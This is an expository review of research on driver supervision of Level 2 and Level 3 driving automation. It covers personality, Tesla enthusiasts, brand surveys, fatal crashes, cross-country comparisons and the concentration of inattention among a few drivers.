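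Nervousness may matter more in takeovers. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* reports an experiment in which 32 drivers, divided into high and low neuroticism, received a warning in two stages between three and nine seconds apart. The nervous drivers tended to take over as soon as they received the takeover message, with a poorer grasp of the situation, while calmer drivers assessed the situation first. Judged by takeover time alone, the nervous drivers would have seemed better. Among the students in the simulated city, who received no takeover request, neuroticism made no difference to how early they took over.

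Openness was the only trait that predicted behavior in that city. Students higher in openness watched the road more and intervened earlier and more often. They also trusted the car less afterward (r = −0.53). The car could handle at least 22 of the 24 emergencies, so most of the extra interventions were unnecessary and are better evidence of caution than of skill. Li and colleagues suggest that automation deprives curious people of a challenge and so lowers their trust. But openness, like sensation seeking, includes an appetite for new experiences, and the sensation seekers on the test track became less attentive to hazards. A liking for novelty therefore doesn't seem to have one predictable effect on monitoring.

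*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which extraverts took over faster. Slower takeovers would be just as easy to explain, because extraverts are thought to need more outside stimulation and should therefore cope worse with a monotonous drive. Li and colleagues found a correlation of almost zero between extraversion and how early people took over, but with only 28 students, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. Their students also had no takeover request to respond to, so the link with faster takeovers remains possible but unconfirmed.

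### Small samples and many correlations

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 reliably takes about 190 people. Each of the driving experiments on automation and personality described here had fewer than a quarter of that number, so they could detect only large effects, and personality rarely has large effects on a single behavior.

Researchers also tend to test many traits against many outcomes. Li and colleagues tested five traits against five measures, and six of the 25 correlations were statistically significant. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would be 72 percent. A strict correction for 25 tests requires a p-value below 0.002, and their smallest was 0.003. That correction is too harsh here because the measures overlap. For example, how often the students took over correlated 0.94 with how early they did so. After correcting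 only for the five traits, the links between openness and both trust and the frequency of checking remain significant, but the links with takeovers don't.

Halama and colleagues tested six traits, including technology affinity, and the result for neuroticism narrowly misses significance after the same kind of correction. They also report p-values of 0.21 and 0.48 for two correlations of the same size, 0.17, and neither p-value is correct for a sample of 38.

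The large surveys have enough people, but they measure both personality and the outcome by self-report. People who tend to agree with statements will describe themselves as imaginative and outgoing and also say that they plan to use a Level 3 car, so the answers will correlate even if personality has no effect. The measures of personality are crude, too. Halama and colleagues used two questions per trait. Nordhoff and Lehtonen started with two but kept only one because the pairs weren't consistent enough, so they measured extraversion only by whether people see themselves as outgoing and sociable.

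Studies have repeatedly linked sensation seeking to risky manual driving. There is no similarly replicated finding for supervising automation, where studies have examined different traits and outcomes, used different questionnaires and seldom repeated one another. Even on attitudes, the earlier studies that Nordhoff and Lehtonen review conflict on whether conscientious people are more or less willing to adopt automated vehicles. Observing how people drive may be more useful than asking about their personality. In *Once a driver, always a driver*, de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) found that people's manual driving style predicted how they took back control from the automation.

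## Enthusiastic owners who test the limits

Some owners read the release notes after a software update and then drive to see what has changed. Such enthusiasts were common among the first owners of Level 2 cars, so they shaped much of what researchers know about how owners use these cars. Enthusiasts might supervise a car well because they make an effort to learn what it can't do. But many learn by experimenting on public roads, and each experiment that ends well may make them more confident.

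### Interest in how things work

Technology affinity is a person's tendency to seek out and explore technical systems. Franke, Attig and Wessel developed a nine-statement questionnaire to measure it and tested it in several studies with more than 1,500 people in total. *Humanoid patient robot for diagnostic training in medical and psychiatric education*, a study from another field, lists the statements. Respondents rate, for example, whether they like testing the functions of new systems, try to understand exactly how a system works, and try to make full use of what it can do.

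People with high technology affinity scores tend to use technical systems more and to report more success in solving technical problems. The scores are at most weakly related to the Big Five personality traits, so a driver's openness is a poor guide to their technology affinity. The questionnaire measures interest rather than knowledge, so a high scorer can enjoy exploring a car's menus without knowing that the car may fail to brake for a stopped truck.

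Different statements on the scale suggest opposite effects on supervision. A driver who tries to understand how the car works should learn where it is likely to fail. A driver who likes testing it may try it at a roundabout it wasn't designed for, and trust it more if it gets through without trouble. But a few successful tests are weak evidence. Ten successful roundabouts rule out only failure rates above about one in four, at 95 percent confidence.

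There is little direct evidence on affinity and driving. In *Effectiveness and User Perception of an In-Vehicle Voice Warning for Hypoglycemia*, affinity correlated 0.70 with people's intention to use a spoken warning about low blood sugar. Only ten people took part, so the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.9. Wanting a warning is also very different from supervising automation. Most of what researchers know about how enthusiasts drive comes from talking to owners.

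### What 103 Tesla users reported

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. The interviews took place by video call in the first half of 2022 and lasted 78 minutes on average. All the users had Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways. About four in five also had Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished Level 2 system that worked on city streets as well.

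The researchers recruited through owners' forums and social media, so they reached people who liked talking about their cars. Tesla had already selected who could join the Beta program, starting with people such as owners' club presidents and YouTubers and then adding drivers with high safety scores. The interviewees had used Autopilot for more than two years on average, and 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers.

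| What people described | With Autopilot | With Full Self-Driving Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less workload | 73 | – |
| More workload | – | 25 |
| Driving with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Using it on roads it wasn't designed for | 48 | – |
| Being more aware of their surroundings | 47 | – |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Taking their hands off the wheel for longer than the car allows | 21 | 2 |
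| Mind-wandering or falling asleep | 15 | – |

These are counts of people, as classified by one researcher. They don't show how common each behavior was, because someone who never mentioned a behavior may still have done it. Some of the misuse was deliberate, and a few owners had found ways to defeat the car's attention checks. Other misuse came from ignorance, as when one owner began by using Autopilot on ordinary streets without realizing it was meant for highways.

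Many also tested the car on purpose. Nine people said they chose routes with the Beta system in mind, often to see how it would handle them. One used an app that picked random addresses around town, and spent evenings looking for situations where the car needed correcting. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) report from the same interviews that new software prompted some drivers to switch the system on briefly to explore its limits. Others stopped using it for a while because of bugs.

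A person testing a car expects it to fail, so they may watch it closely. The interviews fit this idea. Owners said they relaxed with Autopilot but sat tensely and gripped the wheel with the Beta system. One reported taking over from the Beta system 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another estimated giving Autopilot 80 percent of their normal attention and the Beta system 200 percent.

Most of these people used both systems, so their enthusiasm can't explain why they behaved differently with each one. The Beta system's frequent failures probably kept them alert, although they also used it on more demanding roads. Tesla had also told them that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time, and that the company would use their driving data to confirm they could stay in the program.

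### Knowing the rules and breaking them

In *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (2024), whose title quotes an owner, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker used the interviews again to study trust. Most owners knew the rules. Seventy-nine percent said that Autopilot did not make driving autonomous, and 90 percent said that it was a hands-on feature. But 75 percent agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues, though the question's negative wording may have confused some. Ninety-three percent trusted Autopilot, compared with 42 percent for the Beta system.

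Technical knowledge made some owners more cautious. One said they would never trust software completely because it always has problems. But another said they felt safe partly because they were an engineer who loved testing such systems. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that expertise made overtrust less likely at first, but that people who correctly understood the system's limits still misused it.

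On straight roads with a long view ahead, one owner with almost three years' experience would look away for a couple of minutes at a time, while admitting that drivers shouldn't. This driver had replaced Tesla's rule with a personal one based on experience. That is misuse, but whether it is also overreliance depends on how often Autopilot fails on such roads, which no single owner can know. Explaining the car's limits might have helped the owner who didn't know where to use Autopilot, but it would probably have made little difference to this driver.

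The interviews show that well-informed enthusiasts sometimes misuse these systems, but not whether they do so more than other owners, because there was no group of unenthusiastic owners to compare them with. Some of the behavior may have little to do with automation. One driver who now reads email while using Autopilot said they used to read the Wall Street Journal on a phone while driving a Honda Civic.

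A sample of mostly enthusiasts also makes any effect of enthusiasm harder to detect. If affinity varies half as much among participants as among all drivers, a true correlation of 0.3 with misuse will appear as about 0.16. The problem extends beyond Tesla's forums. In *ATI-S*, which introduces a shorter version of the affinity scale, Wessel, Attig and Franke warn that people who volunteer for user studies probably like engaging with technology more than the intended users do.

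The owners' accounts could exaggerate or understate misuse, since some owners may have wanted to look responsible and others may have enjoyed describing how well their cars performed. Further papers don't resolve this, because they draw on the same people. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), for example, analyzes 99 of the same interviews. Agreement between these papers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

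### Three brands and their owners

A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compares different kinds of owners. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 regular users of one of three Level 2 systems. The table combines their results with details of the systems and owners from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

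| | Super Cruise (General Motors) | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 200 | 202 | 202 |
| Comfortable treating the car as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Allows hands off the wheel for long periods | Yes | No | No |
| Can lock out an inattentive driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sex of owners | Mostly men | Mostly men | Roughly equal |
| Age of owners | Mostly over 50 | A quarter under 35 | More evenly spread |

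The 30-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is far too large to be chance, and sex alone can't explain it. About half the ProPILOT owners were men, so even if every owner who was comfortable treating the car as self-driving was a man, only about 24 percent of the men were comfortable doing so. If only sex mattered, an entirely male group of Tesla owners would reach at most 24 percent, but the actual figure was 42 percent. Age isn't a promising explanation, because the two groups with high figures differed in age.

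Enthusiasm is harder to rule out as an explanation. If, to use invented figures, 60 percent of enthusiasts and 5 percent of other drivers were comfortable treating any Level 2 car as self-driving, whatever its design, enthusiasts would have to make up 87 percent of Super Cruise users, 67 percent of Autopilot users and 13 percent of ProPILOT users to produce the survey's results. People who want a car to do more of the driving have a reason to choose a brand that promises it, so the share of enthusiasts probably does differ between brands. Differences this large seem implausible, especially between Cadillac and Tesla owners.

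Design and marketing probably account for much of the rest. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and IIHS describes commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. The name Autopilot evokes an airliner, while ProPILOT Assist sounds more like help for a driver. One owner in the Tesla interviews had written an entire email at the wheel of a Model X but said they couldn't do so in a Model 3 because its cabin camera monitored the driver.

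The systems' attention checks also affect what owners report. About 40 percent of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and could not be restarted, although some were confusing a lockout with a temporary pause. Many ProPILOT users had never received an attention reminder, perhaps because they were more attentive or because their cars were worse at detecting inattention.

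IIHS president David Harkey concluded that early adopters poorly understood the technology's limits. The Tesla interviews suggest this is only part of the explanation, since a driver can know that a car needs supervision and still feel comfortable not supervising it. The survey question also measures an attitude rather than behavior.

Researchers would ideally assign systems to drivers at random to separate the owner's effect on behavior from the car's. They can also follow people from their first drive, as in a month-long observation of new Autopilot users, to see how the same driver's habits change.

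### Two fatal crashes

Two well-known crashes involved drivers who were probably confident with technology. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver was 40, had bought the car new the year before, and used several internet-connected devices for work.

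Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime, but never reached the next stage of warning. Just under two minutes before the crash, he set the speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. He didn't steer or brake after that, and the car didn't detect the truck.

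The 25 seconds alone don't prove inattention, because a driver can watch the road with both hands in their lap. His failure to react to the truck is better evidence. The NTSB found no sign that he was using a device, but his phone and one laptop were too damaged to give conclusive results. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2017) that reports of the driver watching a movie were false.

In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says* identifies the driver as an Apple engineer. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, he didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot.

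Two crashes are too few to show that technical confidence made these men careless. If 80 percent of early Tesla drivers were confident with technology (an invented figure), two crashes chosen at random would both involve such drivers 64 percent of the time, even if confidence had no effect on risk. Enthusiasts may also use Autopilot for more of their driving and so have more chances to crash with it on. To measure the effect of confidence, researchers would need to know how far confident and less confident drivers traveled on Autopilot without crashing.

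The Williston driver's eight speeding violations in about five years could just as easily point to another trait, sensation seeking. The NTSB found that the cars' design contributed to both crashes. In Williston, Autopilot let the driver disengage from driving for long periods, and in Mountain View, the car didn't monitor the driver's attention effectively.

### As the systems reach ordinary buyers

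When Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed owners in early 2022, only drivers selected by Tesla had access to Full Self-Driving Beta. Tesla has since dropped the Beta label and opened the system to ordinary buyers, though it is still Level 2. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that many people considered the Beta release more prone to errors. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that some people now rely on the system heavily.

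Owners may therefore be less alert now than they reported being in 2022. They watched the Beta system closely because it kept making mistakes, and they have less reason to watch a system that makes fewer. Some may now treat it the way earlier owners treated Autopilot, but on city streets with pedestrians and cross traffic.

Ordinary buyers also differ from the first users. Someone who bought a car for other reasons may never explore its driver assistance, so they may know less about its limits but also use it less. Some, like the drivers Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed, avoid the systems or switch them off. Recent research still tends to miss such drivers. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* is based on 17 people who had been actively using Full Self-Driving for at least six months, which excluded anyone who gave up sooner.

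*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners posting videos of themselves sleeping, playing games or working on a laptop while the car drives. People who post such videos are even less representative than forum members, so the videos can't show how common this behavior is. They could still influence other drivers. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that online videos gave some owners a more realistic idea of what the car could do, but led others to trust it too much at first.

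In a 2026 survey reported by Reuters in *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*, transport specialists named misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features as the biggest risks to road safety. This is expert opinion that crash reports can't yet confirm. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, the highest monthly total so far. The total would also grow if more people used the systems or used them for more of their trips, so it can't show whether the risk per mile has risen without data on the distance driven.

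## Differences between countries and cultures

Carmakers sell similar driver assistance in dozens of countries, to people who learned to drive under different rules and on very different roads. Most of the evidence on national differences is about attitudes. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of these people whether they would use an automated car, but have seldom compared how well drivers in different countries watch the road or take back control.

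### Culture, roads and products

Cultural explanations usually start from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on shared values. One of his dimensions, uncertainty avoidance, is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous situations. It doesn't lead to a clear prediction about how drivers supervise a car. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might watch an unfamiliar system closely, refuse to switch it on, or gladly let it drive if they find traffic more stressful than relying on the system.

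Roads and policing also differ between countries. Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers' Intentions to Use Different Functionalities of Conditionally Automated Cars*, cite annual road deaths of 25.9 per 100,000 people in South Africa and 2.8 in Sweden. Drivers who often meet hazards may keep watching the road even when assistance is on, and drivers who expect a fine for holding a phone may not pick one up.

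*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compared about 600 people in China, Europe and the United States and found that Chinese participants were much more accepting of AI-enhanced traffic surveillance. The gap with Americans was 1.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Chinese participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen American about 82 percent of the time. People in China might therefore be more tolerant of a camera inside the car, but participants rated only traffic surveillance.

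Drivers in different countries also use different cars. In the American insurers' survey of three brands, the share of users who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12 to 53 percent by brand within one country. In a hypothetical example, if 70 percent of Level 2 drivers in one country used Autopilot and 30 percent used ProPILOT Assist, and the shares were reversed in another, the survey's rates would imply that 33 percent of drivers were comfortable in the first country and 21 percent in the second. A researcher who knew only the drivers' nationality could mistake this gap for a cultural one. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare drivers in several countries who use the same model, with the same software and the same name for the system.

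### Intentions in 17 countries

The largest comparison comes from L3Pilot, a European research project on Level 3 cars. Louw and colleagues analyzed answers from 18,631 drivers in 17 countries, 1,000 to 1,200 in each. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated how much they agreed that they planned to use a Level 3 car once it became available. Each person answered for one setting, such as motorways or parking. The national averages in this table combine the published averages for each age group.

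| | Plan to use on motorways (1 to 5) | Plan to use for parking (1 to 5) | Respondents under 40 | Say they have adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.4 | 4.2 | 72% | 60% |
| Turkey | 4.1 | 4.1 | 63% | 59% |
| Indonesia | 4.1 | 4.2 | 68% | 45% |
| China | 3.7 | 3.9 | 60% | 61% |
| United States | 3.0 | 3.4 | 43% | 39% |
| Germany | 2.6 | 3.1 | 39% | 24% |

Across the 17 countries, average intention tended to be lower where GDP per person was higher (a correlation of −0.91) and higher where the rate of road deaths was higher (0.74). In *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance*, Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues report that only 28 percent of the 9,118 respondents in eight European countries planned to buy a Level 3 car, although 71 percent thought one would be easy to use.

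The correlation of −0.91 is between national averages, which leave out the differences between people in the same country, so it overstates how much nationality explains individual answers. For motorways, differences between countries account for only about 17 percent of the variation in individual answers. The rest is variation within countries, including random noise in how people answer. Nationality still matters more than age, which accounts for less than 5 percent, or gender, at less than 1 percent. A randomly chosen Chinese respondent would report a stronger intention than a randomly chosen American about two times in three.

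An earlier survey also found a much stronger correlation between national averages than between individual answers. For *Public opinion on automated driving* (2015), Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter paid 5,000 people in 109 countries 30 cents each to fill in a questionnaire, then compared the 40 countries with at least 25 usable responses. People in richer countries were, on average, less comfortable with a car that sends data to the tax authorities. The correlation between a country's average comfort and its GDP per person, adjusted for local prices, was −0.90. Among individuals, the correlation between comfort and personal income was only −0.10.

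National wealth was almost unrelated to how much people would pay for automation, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.13. People in wealthier countries tended to expect partial automation to be less enjoyable, but the correlation (−0.35) fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance.

Wealth, dangerous roads and culture tend to go together, so neither survey can show which of them causes the differences. In Kyriakidis and colleagues' data, countries with higher GDP per person had fewer road deaths per vehicle (a correlation of −0.88). Louw and colleagues suggest that people on dangerous roads either get used to risk or hope that automation will make driving safer. Both explanations are plausible, but 17 national averages are too few to choose between them.

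Uncertainty avoidance is a much weaker predictor than wealth. Hofstede's published scores for it have a correlation of only about −0.1 with the 17 country averages for motorways, although with so few countries the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. Turkey scores 85 on uncertainty avoidance and Sweden 29, yet Turkish drivers were far keener on Level 3 than Swedish drivers.

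Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, pooled and reanalyzed the L3Pilot answers from 2019 and 2020 but did not test for differences between countries. People's beliefs about Level 3 cars, together with their age, gender and experience, accounted for 83 percent of the variation in intention. The beliefs that mattered most were that the car would be useful and enjoyable and that other people would approve.

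That figure probably exaggerates how well beliefs explain intention. The questions about usefulness and intention overlap so much that the two would correlate at about 0.97 without measurement error. Pooling the countries exaggerates it further if people in some countries agree more readily with any statement.

### How survey comparisons go wrong

National habits of answering survey questions, called response styles, could explain a good part of the difference between Indian and German respondents, but they can't explain all of it. If Indians simply agreed more readily than Germans, the gap should be about the same for every setting, but it is 1.8 points for motorways and 1.1 for parking.

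The samples are a more serious problem. Louw and colleagues recruited people through online panels, and 60 percent of the Indian respondents said they had adaptive cruise control, compared with 24 percent of the Germans. A share that high is hard to believe for Indian drivers in general in 2020. The respondents may have been unusually wealthy, misunderstood the question or been too inclined to answer yes. They were also much younger than the Germans, but age doesn't explain the gap in intention. Among people in their thirties, average intention for motorways was still 4.6 in India and 2.7 in Germany.

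Indonesia's results depend even more on who is asked and what they are asked. In L3Pilot, Indonesian drivers were among the keenest. But according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Indonesia came last in the World Risk Poll, where only 8.4 percent of people said they would feel safe in a self-driving car. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Majority of world's population feel self-driving cars are unsafe* shows that the poll included people without internet access, whom an online panel can't reach. The poll asked whether people would feel safe, while L3Pilot asked drivers about their plans. A ranking of countries from either source could be accurate for its sample and question but useless for predicting how drivers behave.

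Kyriakidis and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their respondents were 69 percent male, with a median age of 30, and those in richer countries tended to be older and more often female. Commercial surveys may sample only likely customers. S&P Global Mobility (2025) found that trust in autonomous vehicles was gradually rising among nearly 8,000 people in eight countries, but its annual survey covers people who intend to buy a new vehicle.

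The translation of a questionnaire can shift a whole country's average answer. If a translator chooses a slightly weaker verb for "plan to use", everyone who reads that version will find it easier to agree. L3Pilot used a translation bureau for most countries, but in Finland the project's own partners translated the questionnaire and a different company collected the answers. Any unusual Finnish results could therefore come from Finnish drivers or from these differences in procedure.

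L3Pilot also surveyed countries at different times, nine in the spring of 2019 and the other eight in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic was spreading. The five countries with the strongest intentions for motorways were all in the later group, but so were Spain, Japan and Russia, whose averages were close to the middle. The survey date is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

Even a perfect survey of people's intentions to use Level 3 cars would provide little evidence about how they supervise driver assistance. Hardly any respondents had used such a car, and someone who plans to use one may be an attentive driver or a careless one.

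### The same test in two countries

Few experiments have put drivers from different countries through the same takeover, and those are small. The best matched is *Influence of Traffic Flow and Merging / Diverging Ramp Design on Take-Over performance* (Marinelli, Hassani and colleagues, 2025), which tested 40 drivers in Norway and 40 in Italy, with the same mix of ages and genders in each group. The drivers had five seconds to take back control of a simulated Level 3 car when joining or leaving a motorway.

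In these preliminary results, Norwegians took over faster than Italians in both maneuvers. More experienced drivers took over later in Italy but slightly earlier in Norway, so researchers who tested only one country could have drawn the wrong conclusion about experience in general. However, each group used a laboratory in its own country, so small differences in equipment or in how experimenters gave instructions would look like differences between Italians and Norwegians. The researchers also tracked where drivers looked, but these results cover only driving behavior.

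*Take-Over Time* (Strle, Xing and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 drivers in Slovenia with 20 in the United States. The drivers did tasks such as adjusting the radio while the simulated car drove itself.

| | Slovenia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 18 | 20 |
| Average age | 26 | 41 |
| Braked | 11 | 14 |
| Steered | 7 | 0 |
| Did not respond | 0 | 6 |
| Crashed | 11 | 12 |

The difference in steering is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may be due to age rather than nationality. All the Slovenians were under 40, while half the Americans were 46 or older. Despite their different responses, about 60 percent of each group crashed.

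Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) studied 80 German and Chinese drivers in *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*. Trust rose in both groups after they used a simulated automated car, and Chinese drivers reported more mistrust than Germans. But drivers' reported trust was unrelated to the behavioral measures, which is a good reason not to infer national differences in monitoring from questionnaires.

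Even a well-matched comparison of two countries can't separate culture from other differences between them. If a cultural dimension correlated 0.5 with countries' average takeover times, researchers would need about 29 countries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation. With 40 drivers per country, they would have to test nearly 1,200 people in simulators.

A cheaper method is to measure cultural values in individuals. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study of trust in automated cars that used 17 questions to measure each person's uncertainty avoidance, collectivism and power distance (acceptance of unequal power). Researchers could ask drivers these questions before a takeover experiment to test whether such values predict behavior among people who share roads and laws.

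### China

China has adopted driver assistance unusually fast. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70 percent of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 have combined driver assistance (Level 2), and more than 30 percent have a version that follows a navigation route. With adoption this high, many users are ordinary buyers who never sought out the technology, so comparing Chinese owners with the enthusiasts in American Tesla forums would mix the effects of nationality and enthusiasm.

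Surveys suggest that the Chinese public welcomes automation. Kyriakidis and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Schoettle and Sivak in which more than 84 percent of Chinese respondents had a positive opinion of self-driving vehicles, compared with 43 percent in Japan. Yet the Chinese drivers in the simulator were more mistrustful than the German ones, even though Germans reported much weaker intentions to use automation in L3Pilot. A positive opinion of automation therefore does not necessarily mean that drivers rely on it too much.

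In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" when advertising driver assistance. Terminology is also a main focus of the standards that followed, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета's *В Китае запретят продавать автомобили с неполноценным автопилотом* (2026). Xinhua reports that a mandatory standard for driver assistance, which takes effect in January 2027, covers user instructions and training as well as the technology.

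In October 2026, the ministry also published draft rules on exterior lighting. According to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026), the rules would stop Level 2 cars from displaying the small blue lights that signal assisted driving. Such lights could lead other road users, and perhaps the owner, to think the car needs no supervision.

These restrictions are based on the assumption that names and signals affect how people use their cars. China would be a good place to test this, because the advertising changed within a year, too short a time for a national culture to change much. Researchers could compare how often drivers who bought the same model before and after April 2025 looked away from the road. Because early buyers are usually keener and software updates change the cars, the drivers compared would need to have similar experience and use the same version of the software.

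## How unevenly inattention is spread among drivers

Two groups of drivers can be equally inattentive on average even if everyone in one group looks away from the road a little, while in the other most drivers watch carefully and a few hardly watch at all.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 drivers look away 1 percent of the time under partial automation, and the other 10 look away 20 percent of the time. If all of them use the automation equally, the average is 2.9 percent, and the 10 account for 69 percent of the time spent looking away. If the 10 used it twice as much as the others, they would account for 82 percent. With equal use, halving the inattention of the 10 would lower the average to 1.9 percent, compared with 2.45 percent if the other 90 halved theirs.

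The length of each glance matters too. If a driver can avoid a crash by looking up within two seconds of a hazard appearing, ten two-second glances do no harm. A single 20-second glance takes the same total time, but the driver will notice a hazard too late if it appears in the first 18 seconds. Gaspar and Carney, in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, found that drivers made longer single glances with the automation on, and suggested that drivers may be more willing to make long "outlier" glances. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* also reports longer glances away from the road with Autopilot active. Researchers need results for each driver to tell whether everyone makes such glances occasionally or a few people make them often.

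### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

The clearest results come from Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, a joint study by IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39.

Autopilot then measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent reminder on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, it usually added chimes, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Tesla has since started using the cabin camera to monitor drivers, so the results apply to an older safeguard.

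The cars issued 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. Drivers averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381. Because a count can't be negative, a standard deviation that large means a few people had far more alerts than the rest. Given these figures, the driver with the most alerts must have had between about 760 and 1,600, which is 20 to 41 percent of the total, compared with 7 percent if every driver had the same number.

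Some of this spread arises because certain drivers used Autopilot for many more miles than others. But alerts per mile also varied widely. The uncertainty in the researchers' estimate for the first week implies that roughly a third of such drivers would have fewer than 100 or more than 690 alerts per 1,000 miles.

Serious lapses were even more concentrated. Only 72 alerts went beyond the silent reminder, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 lockouts, another had two, two had one each, and ten had none. The driver with 12 lockouts tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip after three of them, once after only two seconds.

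Chance alone would make the counts somewhat uneven, but it is unlikely to explain why one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. If 16 lockouts fell at random on 14 equally attentive people who drove the same distance, about four people would have none, and the chance that any one person would have 12 or more is less than one in a billion. Even someone who had driven half of all the Autopilot miles would have that many only about 4 percent of the time. In this sample, brief lapses were common, but most of the prolonged ones came from one person.

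Alerts are an imperfect measure of inattention, though. In about half of the episodes that stopped at the silent reminder, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts in which the video showed the driver's hands. A newcomer watching the road could easily miss a silent message on the central screen, but the chimes are harder to miss, so twelve lockouts probably reflect prolonged inattention or a decision to ignore the alerts. The sensor can also miss inattention, since a driver who reads a phone while pulling lightly on the wheel triggers no alert.

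The video suggests that drivers who had many alerts were also more distracted. Across all episodes, drivers spent an average of 35 percent of the time around an alert on activities such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger. The figure was 23 to 26 percent before and after the silent reminders in a statistical model that gave individual drivers more equal weight. The simplest explanation is that the drivers with the most alerts raised the overall average.

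One driver can also account for much of an apparent trend. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of silent reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64 percent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its alerts. Lockouts also fell, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But the other three drivers had only four lockouts between them all month, so at least five of the first week's nine came from one driver, and the fall could largely reflect that driver learning to avoid them.

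### Three groups in the same Volvo

In the companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 people in the Boston area borrowed 2017 Volvo S90s for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on distractions that use the eyes and hands, such as phones, food, grooming and the car's controls.

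| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | Improved steering | Improved steering, stronger reminders |
| Hours with Pilot Assist | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
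| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that some drivers multitasked more over time, while others were more distracted from the start. These findings describe groups, and individuals within each group may have differed just as much.

Group C made up less than a third of the drivers but accounted for 82 percent of the time with Pilot Assist and about 93 percent of the distracted time with it. Their share of the distracted time was so high mostly because they used the system more, and partly because they were distracted for more of the time they used it. For this group, the researchers had changed the recruitment criteria to require driving at least 100 highway miles a week, and the training emphasized the benefits of the automation. In the journal version, *Behavior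 change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that spending so much time on roads where the system works well may have led these drivers to multitask sooner.

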